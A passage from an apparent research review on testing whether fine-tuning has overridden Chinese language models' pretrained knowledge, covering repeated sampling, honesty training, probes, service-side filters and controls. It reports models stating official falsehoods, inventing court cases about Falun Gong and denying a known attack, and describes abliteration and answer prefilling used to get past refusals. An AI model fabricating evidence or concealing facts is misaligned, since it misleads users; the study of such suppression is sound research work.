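The table shows how many of the facts each model stated in an average response, followed by the results over ten responses. Over ten responses, a fact counts as stated if the model stated it more often than it contradicted it, and as contradicted if the reverse is true.

| Model | Stated, one response | Stated, ten responses | Contradicted, ten responses | Never mentioned |
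|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 69% | 22% | 9% |
| Qwen3-32B after honesty training | 55% | 77% | 17% | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14% | 26% | 44% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after honesty training | 52% | 73% | 20% | 7% |

Both Qwen models stated more facts when the question was repeated. Some of this gain is unrelated to censorship, since no single answer covers everything and GPT-4.1 mini also stated more facts over ten responses than in one. The contradictions are better evidence that fine-tuning overrode pretrained knowledge, although the comparison is biased in GPT-4.1 mini's favor because the facts came from its own answers.

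These totals don't show how often a model contradicted itself from one sample to the next, which is the number that matters most for detecting overrides. A fact counts as stated whether the model states it all ten times or states it six times and contradicts it four times. Casademunt and colleagues have released their transcripts, so someone could count the contradictions.

The honesty training used examples unrelated to the censored subjects. In some, a model answered honestly even though its instructions encouraged deception, and in others it admitted to an earlier deception. After this training, Qwen3-VL-8B stated 73% of the facts over ten responses, up from 26%. Since the training data didn't contain those facts, Casademunt and colleagues conclude that the model already knew them. The gain for Qwen3-32B was much smaller, from 69% to 77%.

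Some of the recovered facts may be guesses rather than memories, however. Once a model has become more likely to criticise the Chinese government, it could guess from the question that, for example, human rights groups have reported torture. Questions about invented incidents would show how often the model guesses. The training also left many falsehoods in place, and 37% of the smaller model's responses still contradicted at least one fact.

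It is also unclear how much the honesty training itself contributed. Training on ordinary chat data from Alpaca, a standard training set, made the models more truthful too, though less so. When the researchers kept the same questions but used answers written by DeepSeek, honesty fell. Further training on any subject may partly undo the censorship, as long as the new answers don't come from another censored model.

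Changing what came before the question could have a much larger effect than repeating the question. DeepSeek-R1-0528 produced 26% of the facts over ten responses to the plain questions. It produced 92% when unrelated questions with truthful answers came first. The same change raised the figure for Qwen3.5-397B from 40% to 67%. This fits the prediction that repeating one prompt misses much of an override that depends on context.

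Removing a model's refusals was less reliable. Abliteration cut Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals from 18% of responses to under 1%, but the share of responses that contradicted a fact rose from 45% to 58%. Lin also found that Qwen2 repeated the official line once it could no longer refuse. Frank's study, using probes and ablation, describes a shift from refusal to a steady narrative. In Qwen3-32B, by contrast, abliteration reduced both refusals and falsehoods.

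### A set chosen for its mixed answers

How Casademunt and colleagues chose their questions limits what the mixed answers can show. In the first round of scoring, a false answer earned 0, a refusal 50 and a correct answer 100. Questions with lower averages were more likely to be selected. A question that Qwen3-32B always refused would average 50, while one that drew three false answers and two correct ones would average 40. The researchers say they preferred questions that the model sometimes lied about and sometimes answered truthfully over questions that it always refused. They expected abliteration to overcome consistent refusals easily, which would have made the test less interesting.

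That is a sensible way to build a test of honesty methods, but it means that the 90 questions can't show how often overrides make a model inconsistent. A consistent refusal is also an override if the base model would have answered, and the selection made such cases less likely to be included. It allowed consistent falsehoods, since a question with five false answers would average 0 and rank first, but the totals over ten responses don't show how many of the 90 questions consistently drew false answers.

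The set also has no equally difficult questions on uncensored subjects, so it can't be used to estimate how often a test for inconsistency would raise a false alarm. To measure both kinds of error, researchers could sample all 960 original questions many times, along with a matched set on a subject such as the history of Brazil, and compare the censored models with their own base models. Casademunt and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini for comparison, an uncensored model whose answers don't show what Qwen3 had learned before post-training.

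### Asking a model to check its own answer

A tester who has only one answer can still look for a contradiction by asking the model whether that answer is accurate. Casademunt and colleagues tried this by either presenting the response as another model's work or asking the model to confess in the same conversation. They also trained probes on the models' internal activity.

| Method | Qwen3-32B: untruthful flagged | Qwen3-32B: truthful flagged | Qwen3-VL-8B: untruthful flagged | Qwen3-VL-8B: truthful flagged |
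|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 90% | 6% | 99% | 6% |
| Model judges response as another's | 81% | 8% | 96% | 29% |
| Model asked to confess | 78% | 27% | 21% | 52% |
| Probe | 86% | 43% | 69% | 3% |

When the response appeared to come from another model, Qwen3-32B judged it with a balanced accuracy of 86%, close to GPT-4.1 mini's 92%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's success rates on truthful and untruthful responses. The smaller model reached 83%, though the false-alarm rate used to calculate it is uncertain by about ±9 percentage points.

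The model clearly contradicts itself across related prompts, making a claim in one conversation and rejecting it in another, much as the model trained on inverse-cube gravity did. The smaller model did badly when asked to confess, admitting fault more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. Evidently a model can fail to admit a falsehood that it would recognise in someone else's work.

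These accuracy figures apply only to clear cases and exclude responses where the honesty score and the fact counts disagreed. A response counted as truthful if it scored above 50 for honesty, stated more than half of the facts and contradicted none. It counted as untruthful if it scored 50 or below and stated no more than half of the facts, however many it contradicted. An evasive answer could therefore count as untruthful without containing a false claim, and a model might flag it by recognising its evasive tone or official rhetoric, which is easier than knowing what happened.

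If only 100 of 1,000 audited answers were untruthful, a model that judged its own answers at Qwen3-32B's rates would flag 81 untruthful answers and about 75 truthful ones, so about half of the flags would be correct. At the smaller model's rates, only about a quarter of the flags would be correct.

The probe results are harder to interpret. Casademunt and colleagues trained each probe on 306 pairs of conversations in which the model gave the same statement. The conversations in each pair differed only in whether the user had asked for accurate or false information. The probes did reasonably well on the censored answers, which the researchers consider further evidence that the models represent whether their own statements are true.

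But the same probes did poorly on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Given one false and one true answer, they would rate the false one as more deceptive about 61% of the time in Qwen3-32B and 53% in the smaller model, where chance is 50%. They did better on conversations in which a model played a deceptive role, at 79% and 82%. The probes may therefore detect internal activity that goes with intending to mislead, or with following an instruction to mislead, rather than falsehood itself. Detecting that activity could be just as useful for finding overrides, but it would not show that the model knows the correct answer.

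### Hidden or half-remembered?

Casademunt and colleagues worked mostly on well-known subjects, where the facts probably appear many times in a large model's training data. Concealment is harder to establish for a recent event. On 11 November 2024, Fan Weiqiu drove a car into a crowd at a sports centre in Zhuhai, in southern China, and killed 35 people. China executed him in January 2025. Researchers at MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, wanted to know whether Kimi K2, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, would reveal information about the attack that it had learned in training.

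The model's answers changed repeatedly. At first it denied that there was any credible report of a large attack in Zhuhai. When the investigator mentioned a car, it described a car attack but dated it 11 October and falsely added that the driver had got out and slashed people. In a new conversation, it praised the police and called the attack an isolated case, then gave the correct date. When the investigator asked about Fan's fate, it replied that officials had released no information. It later gave the attacker's age as 43, although Fan was 62.

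The investigators gave up and assumed the model didn't know, but an automated agent later found that it did. In a repeat of that investigation, the agent supplied the opening words of an answer, which named Fan but didn't mention any punishment. The model completed the answer with the death sentence and the exact date of the execution. When later asked a question without this help, the model denied that any record of the attack existed.

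A model is unlikely to guess an execution date correctly, so this one had learned the date. The October date and the slashing look more like guesses. The researchers thought poor recall and censorship were both involved, and suspected the model had been trained on relatively little text from after June 2024. An investigator who didn't already know the facts would have had two dates for the attack and no good way to choose between them.

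More sampling might have helped, since true answers that survived fine-tuning should agree with each other, while guesses should vary. If the investigators had asked for the date in a hundred fresh conversations, 11 November might have come up far more often than any other date. Such a pattern can't show up in a handful of conversations where each question was worded differently and often followed from earlier ones.

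The MATS researchers also turned the case into a test for automated investigators that did not know about the attack. When they started with no information, the investigators found it especially hard to discover what had happened. In a preliminary trial, access to the logit lens and token probabilities didn't improve their results.

The false story can also be quite consistent, so someone looking only for contradictions might find few. One of the researchers, who knew nothing about Falun Gong, questioned a Qwen3 model about it and came to believe it was a small organisation whose members had gone to prison for ordinary crimes such as fraud. The model had invented specific court cases to support this account. Falun Gong had tens of millions of practitioners at its peak, and international investigations have documented mass arbitrary detention and torture of its members.

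### When DeepSeek's reasoning and answer differ

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a tester can also look for contradictions between the reasoning and the final answer. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) compared the two in DeepSeek-R1 on 646 topics. They took the topics from China Digital Times, an archive of material that Chinese authorities have censored, and asked the model in Mandarin to comment on each as a social issue in China.

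On 72 topics (about 11%), the reasoning contained at least one keyword from the question, but the final answer contained none. Most of these topics involved criticism of the Chinese government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. Another 12 topics produced an error message or a blank answer. Neither problem occurred with 20 comparison topics, such as global warming and the assassination of Shinzo Abe.

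These gaps show that the model had understood the question before it gave an irrelevant answer, but not that it had recalled the suppressed facts. The keywords came from the question, so the reasoning could contain them just by restating it. A model that knew nothing about an event could produce the same pattern if it recognised the subject as sensitive.

In a second comparison, Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to another model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated V3's output as the answer R1 should have given. On topics about specific events, "transparency" appeared in V3's version but not in R1's answer 52 times, and "fact" or "evidence" 58 times. This suggests that R1's answers tended to leave out certain kinds of analysis. However, the researchers compared only one text from each model, and R1 ran at a high temperature, 1.3. Two answers from R1 would also have differed in wording, and the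 comparison doesn't show by how much.

The source of the omissions is also uncertain, because Qiu and colleagues used DeepSeek's own online service. Some requests produced the message "Content Exists Risk", so a filter outside the model was active at least sometimes. It might also have replaced some of the model's answers with irrelevant ones. But CEIAS cites a study that ran DeepSeek-R1's weights locally and still found censorship, so filters can't account for all of it.

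### Filters outside the model

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, measured how such filters behave. In March 2025, they tested the online chat services of Baidu, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen with 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They repeated each test five times and decrypted the traffic between their computer and the service, so they could compare what the service sent with what appeared on the screen.

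Sometimes the model answered and the service hid the answer. When asked who leads China, Qwen's service sent a reply naming Xi Jinping in its network traffic but showed the user only a warning about inappropriate content. DeepSeek and Qwen often sent nearly the whole answer before blocking it.

If DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question before generating an answer, it did so in all five tests. Filters that checked the generated answer were much less consistent, and blocked only 29 of 349 affected queries every time. The model samples its answers at random, so the same question can pass on one attempt and fail on the next, depending on whether a forbidden phrase appears in the answer.

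A tester could mistake the effects of these filters for those of post-training. A filter that blocks a question every time would look like a thorough override, even if post-training had not changed the model's knowledge or behaviour. The override would look partial if the filter blocked only some of the answers, even if the model itself gave the same true answer on every attempt.

Ablove and colleagues found that Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao blocked the same questions in simplified and traditional Chinese but a largely different set in English. Qwen's service blocked two questions about disputed sovereignty in English and usually answered them in full in Chinese. Its filters alone could therefore make the model seem to know different things in different languages.

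Some studies deliberately count such blocks as refusals. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) does so for an error code that Ablove and colleagues also observed in Qwen's service. This makes sense for measuring what users can find out. The study also compares political requests with equally harmful non-political ones, which helps separate political censorship from general caution. But neither choice shows whether a refusal came from the model's weights or from a filter.

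This objection applies less to Casademunt and colleagues' experiments on the two smaller Qwen models. They chose models that fit on a single graphics processor and used methods that required access to the weights, so a service's filter probably didn't cause the mixed answers. Testers who use online services could rerun a sample of their questions on downloaded weights to check whether the inconsistency remains.

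### Official framing in English and Mandarin

CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, including Taiwan. When asked how Australia views the current international order, Kimi K2.5 soon turned to China and its promotion of "a community with a shared future for mankind". Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how far unnecessary material about China had displaced the subject, and CEIAS counted scores of 2 and 3 as official framing. CEIAS analyzed Taiwan separately because including it would have skewed the results.

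On the ten most affected topics, the share of answers with official framing rose from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a similar difference in an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking. The model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when tested in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

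The CEIAS experiment ran each question once in each language at temperature 0, so it measures how answers change with the prompt but not how they vary when the same prompt is repeated. It also used OpenRouter, which passes requests to various companies that host the models. These companies may add their own instructions or use modified versions of the models. The English and Mandarin runs took place almost four weeks apart, so some of the difference between them could have come from a change of host. Claude's scoring might also be more or less strict in Mandarin than in English.

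Even if the difference lies in the models themselves, pretraining could have caused it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public collection of Chinese web text for passages that closely matched news scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 1.64% of the documents, and in up to 24% of those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Most of the matching documents did not come from known government or news sites, so a developer could not remove most of them by excluding those sites.

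The researchers then gave Llama 2 13B, an American model, extra pretraining on news articles scripted by the Chinese state, followed by ordinary post-training in English. The model was never trained to censor anything, but after only 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and general Chinese web text had weaker effects. The change was strongest in Chinese but also appeared in other languages, especially Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese.

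Commercial American models also answer differently depending on the language of the prompt. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language, and had nine research assistants choose which of each pair was more favourable to China's government. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that weren't about China. In a similar test with a language model as the judge, the figure was 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus.

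A difference between a model's answers in two languages is not enough to show that fine-tuning has overridden its pretrained knowledge. A model pretrained on Chinese text that praises the government and English text that criticizes it could give conflicting answers just by reproducing both.

Pretraining may not explain the whole difference between languages in the CEIAS results. Waight and colleagues measured which of two answers was more favourable, which a slight difference in tone can decide, whereas CEIAS counted answers that had largely stopped discussing the country in question. Censored news might teach a model a pro-government view of Chinese politics, but it less obviously explains why a model would answer a question about Estonia's human rights record by talking about China. Training that rewards safe answers on sensitive topics would explain this better. Qwen 3.5 had no such difference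 between languages, although it presumably also learned from a great deal of Chinese text.

Both causes could also act together. Suppose a base model gives the official framing in 1% of English answers and 10% of Chinese ones because of its pretraining data. Post-training then pushes towards that framing equally hard in both languages, with a scaled margin of 2.7. If every question behaves alike, the formula for the shift in log-odds gives 13% in English and 62% in Chinese, so the gap between the languages grows from 9 percentage points to 49.

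Researchers could separate these causes by running the base and post-trained versions of one model on their own hardware and sampling answers in both languages. If the difference comes entirely from pretraining, the gap in log-odds between English and Chinese should be about the same in both versions, however much the percentages change. If post-training had a stronger effect in Chinese, the gap should be larger in the post-trained model.

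## Other reasons why answers vary

Conflicting text in a model's pretraining data can be enough to make it answer differently in different languages. Answers can also vary because the model lacks the relevant knowledge, the question is hard or the measurement is faulty, among other reasons. A tester has to rule out these causes before treating inconsistency as a sign that fine-tuning has overridden pretrained knowledge.

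### When the model doesn't know

Semantic entropy became widely known as a way to detect ignorance. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to look for confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on something irrelevant, such as the random seed (the number that starts the random draws). One of their questions was about the protein stard10, which transports fats. When they asked Llama 2 Chat 70B what stard10 does, its answers included controlling a growth pathway, the cell's internal skeleton, the formation of egg and sperm cells, and the breakdown of fats.

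The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. With ten samples per question, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning.

This success complicates using inconsistency to find overrides. The method also wasn't meant for the cases most like an override. Farquhar and colleagues exclude models that are consistently wrong because they learned a common misconception, and models that "lie" to earn a reward.

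Consistent errors seem to make up a larger share of all errors as models improve. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took 15 samples per question at temperature 0.5, plus the model's most likely answer, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but as many or slightly more self-consistent errors. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, because answers that all mean the same thing have an entropy of zero. Tan and colleagues suggest that consistent errors may come from misconceptions in the training data or biases introduced by supervised training, but they tested neither explanation.

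Semantic entropy has also done badly on a recent model. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, applied the standard version to GPT-5.4 on seven benchmarks and got AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.62. When a model was wrong, its sampled answers often fell into a single group, as happened for 39% of wrong answers on a set of ambiguous trivia questions and 99% on a set of financial summaries.

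Some of these answers may have differed in ways the grouping missed. Pawar and colleagues put two answers in the same group if their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) were similar enough, and two long summaries that disagree about one figure can have very similar embeddings. A measure that used degrees of similarity instead of groups scored 0.750 on the summaries, while standard semantic entropy scored 0.492 on the same samples. But both scored about 0.63 on the ambiguous trivia. A tester who finds a model's answers consistent should therefore read some of them before concluding that they agree.

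### Questions with several good answers

A model's answers will also vary if the question allows more than one, even when the model knows the subject well. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Don't You Know?* with 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single right answer. Another has more than one right answer, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out a key detail, so nobody could answer it without asking for clarification.

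Researchers tested 16 ways of measuring uncertainty on five models and scored each by how well it picked out the bad answers. On their scale, 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on questions with a single answer, 0.429 on questions with several, and 0.444 on a mixture of single-answer and incomplete questions. Every other method got worse in the same way.

A model has a semantic entropy of 0.69 whether it splits its answers evenly between the Royalists and the Parliamentarians or between a true answer and a trained falsehood. Many political questions, including Lin's request to "Tell me about Taiwan", are as open-ended as the one about factions, so they are poor tests for overrides unless the tester checks specific claims within the answers.

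The sets of three are also a good model for control questions. Because the subject and format stay nearly the same within a set, a difference in the results probably comes from the one feature that Goloburda and colleagues changed. The VETO benchmark similarly swaps only the people in each passage.

### Hard questions

Even when a question has one right answer and the model has the knowledge to work it out, it may go wrong in a different way on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

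error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if its mistakes follow no pattern.

This measure can distinguish equally accurate models. Suppose two models each choose the right option on a four-option question 25% of the time. If one picks the same wrong option whenever it is wrong, variance accounts for 25% of its squared error. If the other spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options, variance accounts for 50%. The model that repeats one wrong answer looks more like a case of partial override, and the other looks like it is guessing.

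Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. On all of them, the models made less coherent errors when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models tend to reason for longer on harder questions, but difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because among repeated attempts at the same question, those with longer reasoning were also less coherent, though about equally accurate.

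Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were no more coherent and sometimes less so, although this trend is noisy.

A tester who compares sensitive questions with equally hard neutral ones should therefore also check that the model reasons about both for a similar length of time. On the two multiple-choice benchmarks, this study's variance figures include some prompt sensitivity as well as resampling variance, because each attempt had different worked examples in the prompt.

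The researchers believe the training goals behind their tasks were mostly sound, but they worry that bias would come to dominate as models become more capable if a goal is badly specified. Rewarding a false answer has the same effect when answers are judged by whether they are true. A more capable model might then repeat the falsehood more consistently, making the override harder to detect by sampling.

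### Noise from the hardware and the judge

Some of the variation that testers record doesn't come from the model's knowledge or training. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku classified each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

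Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of the requests received different labels under different seeds at temperature 0, and 12% to 24% did at temperature 1. Some of these changes may come from incomplete overrides. But the seed should make no difference at temperature 0, so something else must have caused the changes there.

One of the two causes Larsen found was the computation itself, probably because of the same kind of rounding errors that changed the Feynman biographies. Qwen 2.5 7B produced identical text under all five seeds for only 154 of the 876 requests, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 643.

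The other was the judge, which sometimes gave different labels to identical texts. For Qwen 2.5, it did this on 9 of the 154 requests where all five responses were identical. At least 9 of the model's 81 changes at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge alone. The true number could be much higher, because this check can't detect the judge's mistakes on responses that differ by even one character. If the judge were equally unreliable on all 876 requests, it would give mixed labels to about 51 of them. But for Llama it gave mixed labels to only 1 of 643, so the noise depends heavily on the responses.

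The choice of labels also affects how inconsistent the answers appear. Over all 20 combinations of seed and temperature, an average of 24.9% of requests received more than one label. Counting partial compliance as full compliance reduced this to 17.8%, and counting it as refusal reduced it to 11.4%. Before attributing small differences to the model, a tester should estimate this kind of noise by having the judge label the same responses several times.

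### Sources that disagree

Conflicts within the pretraining text are harder to separate from overrides because they can also leave a model with two competing answers. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) uses the term "intra-memory knowledge conflict" for cases where a model answers similar questions differently, mainly because of contradictory training data. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) describes disputed facts and facts that change over time as two sources of such conflict. For example, texts from 2015 and 2025 can name different prime ministers and both be correct for their dates.

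Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, created conflicts of this kind on purpose. He trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then calculated the correct solution's share of the probability,

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(false)]

where the sum covers every wrong solution that his error generator could produce. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

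A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a 59% share when the errors were random, but only 48.8% when they all followed one false rule (49.3% after adjusting for differences in length). Most of the consistent false rules tested did about as well as the truth, although the correct solution kept a small advantage over one of them. A model can therefore be split almost evenly between a true answer and a false one before any post-training.

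When sources disagree, answers can also depend on style. Krestnikov cites earlier work in which models facing conflicting information followed cues such as formality. The formula for a mixture of characters can describe this if the characters stand for types of source. Suppose reference books name the Nile as the longest river 95% of the time and travel blogs do so 20% of the time. If a formally worded question makes the model continue as a reference book with 90% probability and as a blog with 10%, it will name the Nile about 88% of the time. If a casual question changes those probabilities to 20% and 80%, the figure falls to 35%. The answers vary in this example even though fine-tuning hasn't overridden any pretrained knowledge.

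Answers also vary with the sources named in the prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open models contradictory information attributed to invented sources. The models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to those from individuals and social media, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. The contradictions were in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how models handle contradictions in their pretraining text.

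Post-training can change how a model handles conflicting information even when nobody intended to change any particular answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models with prompts that contradicted facts they had memorised. The phrasing of the question could strongly affect whether a model relied on its memory or on the prompt. Post-training also changed how much models relied on each, in different ways in different model families. If a post-trained model is more sensitive to wording than its base model, that could therefore be a general side effect of training, which could be checked by testing both models on neutral questions.

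### Rules that contradict each other

A conflict can also lie entirely within post-training. Some developers guide training with a specification, a document that sets out how a model should behave, and its rules can clash. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for such clashes in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values and gave them to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model scored each response from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value, and the researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

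They then compared the responses of five OpenAI models with OpenAI's published specification. The judges found fault with all five responses for 0.7% of the requests where the models disagreed least, and for 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. Some of these requests had no response that satisfied every rule. For example, the answer to a question might have a legitimate use in research but also help someone cause harm. Giving it would break a safety rule, while refusing would break the rule to "assume best intentions".

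These results compare models that differ in size and training, so they don't show that any one model would change its answer when asked again. The refusal study gives some evidence that one might. Larsen found that 89% of 112 copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of 20 responses had the same label. None of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable. Larsen's explanation is that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm, while the models are uncertain whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harmful. The categories are rough because they came from keyword matching.

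Contradictory rules don't always lead to disagreement. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification required them to present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion. The language models that judged compliance agreed with each other only about 70% of the time, so some apparent contradictions may be differences in how these judges interpreted the rules.

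### Drifting answers and contrary bets

Answers can also drift when a model gives them one after another in a single conversation, as Llama-3.1-8B's did on commonsense questions. Kim and colleagues compared this drift with what they would expect from a coherent set of beliefs. If θₙ is the model's set of probabilities after n answers, its expected value at any later point should equal its present value:

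E[θₙ₊ₖ | answers so far] = θₙ

A forecaster's probabilities should form a martingale, which means the forecaster should not expect to be more confident tomorrow than today. Llama failed this test early on because its average probabilities shifted systematically. When the researchers put five independently sampled answers in the prompt beforehand, most of the drift disappeared. They suggest that the model's own earlier answers give it a rough summary of its uncertainty.

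A model pressed several times can change its answer even on commonsense questions that no developer had a reason to censor. So if a tester gets a different answer on the fifth attempt, that alone doesn't show that persistence has uncovered suppressed knowledge.

A model's actions can also conflict with its stated beliefs. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, asked seven models how likely various future events were, then had them bet on the same events in a simulated market. No model bet on the side favoured by its stated probability in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models often did so in less than half. Yet the bets were consistent with each other, as the direction of a model's bets under one payoff rule had a correlation of about 85–90% with their direction under another.

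The models' bets may have differed from their stated estimates because the betting prompt gave the market's odds and described the market as fair, which was a reason for a model to revise its estimate before betting. The mismatch looks as if the models acted on one belief while stating another, as we might expect if training had changed only what they say. However, the questions all opened after the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the models had no knowledge of the outcomes to suppress.

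Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether they backed down. On a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B was most likely to abandon the answers it was most confident in when confidence was measured by the answer's probability. The pattern reversed when confidence was measured by how often the answer came up in repeated samples. Giving up an answer under pressure therefore does not necessarily show which answer the model believed.

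### Four patterns and their controls

Suppose a tester asks a model, in 100 separate conversations, how many people died when soldiers fired on a particular crowd. Historians accept a figure of about 300, while the country's government says 12.

Three controls can help explain the results. The tester can ask the base model the same question. They can ask a matched neutral question about an equally well-documented shooting that happened in another country and that the developer had no reason to censor. They can also ask about something the model cannot know, such as an invented shooting, to see how it answers when it has no knowledge to suppress.

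| Pattern | Causes that fit | Most useful control | Result that suggests an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stable camps: 60 answers say 300 and 40 say 12 | Partial override, disagreeing sources, contradictory rules, an ambiguous question | Base model | It says 300 nearly every time |
| Many scattered answers: figures from 5 to 2,000 | Ignorance, difficulty | Matched neutral question and invented event | None directly, but 300 appears far more often than guessing would explain |
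| One fixed falsehood: all 100 answers say 12 | Nearly complete override, a falsehood learned in pretraining | Base model | It says 300 |
| A change only with wording: always 12 when asked directly, always 300 in a list of the decade's worst shootings | Override that doesn't generalise, disagreeing sources, ordinary prompt sensitivity | Matched neutral question and base model, each with both wordings | Only the post-trained model changes its answer, and only on the sensitive question |

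How to interpret the two camps depends heavily on the base model. If 300 appears in 95% of the base model's answers, post-training has substantially lowered the log-odds of the true figure, by about 2.5. If 300 appears in 62% of them, the shift is less than 0.1 and the model probably learned the split from its sources. Comparison with the base model cannot distinguish deliberate censorship from a clash between two rules, such as one requiring accuracy and another requiring deference to official figures. To distinguish them, the tester could ask about a disputed death toll to which only one of the rules applies. The question might also be ambiguous, if 12 is the number of soldiers who died.

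Scattered answers usually mean that the model hasn't learned the fact, and equally scattered answers to the neutral question would support this. The question about the invented shooting shows how answers vary when there is no fact to learn. If 12 of 100 answers to the real question are 300, and no figure appears more than twice in answers to the invented one, the model has probably learned something about the real event. If the base model reliably outputs 300 while the post-trained model's answers are scattered, post-training has impaired recall of the fact without teaching a replacement, which is closer to unlearning than to an override.

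When the model repeats one fixed falsehood, the invented shooting can rule out the possibility that it says 12 whenever it needs a death toll. To rule out other explanations, the tester needs the base model. A model from an unrelated developer is a weak substitute. Tan and colleagues found that on questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors only 9.6% of the time. If both models said 12, they might have learned it from similar text. If only one did, that would be weak evidence, because most consistent errors seem to be specific to one model anyway.

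Elazar and colleagues found that answers can change with wording even without post-training, so the tester should try both wordings on the neutral question too. If the answer changes there as well, the model is generally sensitive to wording. If it doesn't, but the base model's answer to the sensitive question changes in the same way, the likely cause is disagreement among sources. The invented event can also show an effect of wording. If a model lists an invented shooting and gives it hundreds of victims, it may have taken the number from the request for the "worst" shootings rather than from memory.

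## Repeated sampling compared with probes and other internal readings

If a model gives the same false answer to a question a hundred times, asking again is unlikely to reveal more. The true answer may still be in the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. Reading activations requires access to the model's weights, and researchers usually do it with a probe. A probe can detect knowledge that the model never states, but it can also pick up many things other than knowledge.

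### How a supervised truth probe works

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, often several thousand of them. To build a truth probe, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, run each one through the model, and save the activation h at one layer and one token. They then fit a formula that turns the activation into a probability that the statement is true:

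p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The term w · h multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. Fitting adjusts the weights w and the constant b until true statements score close to 1 and false ones close to 0. The model itself doesn't change. Researchers usually fit a probe at every layer, choose the best layer using one set of statements, and measure accuracy on another.

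In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a simpler method was about as accurate as a trained probe. They reduced the activations of 11 models to a few dimensions, averaged those for correct and incorrect answers separately, and classified each new activation by which average it was closer to. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 25 labelled examples were enough to reach 90% of the AUROC achieved with the full dataset.

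A probe's accuracy also depends on which token it reads. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let models answer in whole sentences and trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones. On trivia questions, a probe on the last token of Mistral-7B-Instruct's response had an AUROC of 0.71. Reading the end of the answer itself instead, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, raised this to 0.85. The best method that used only the model's output probabilities reached 0.75.

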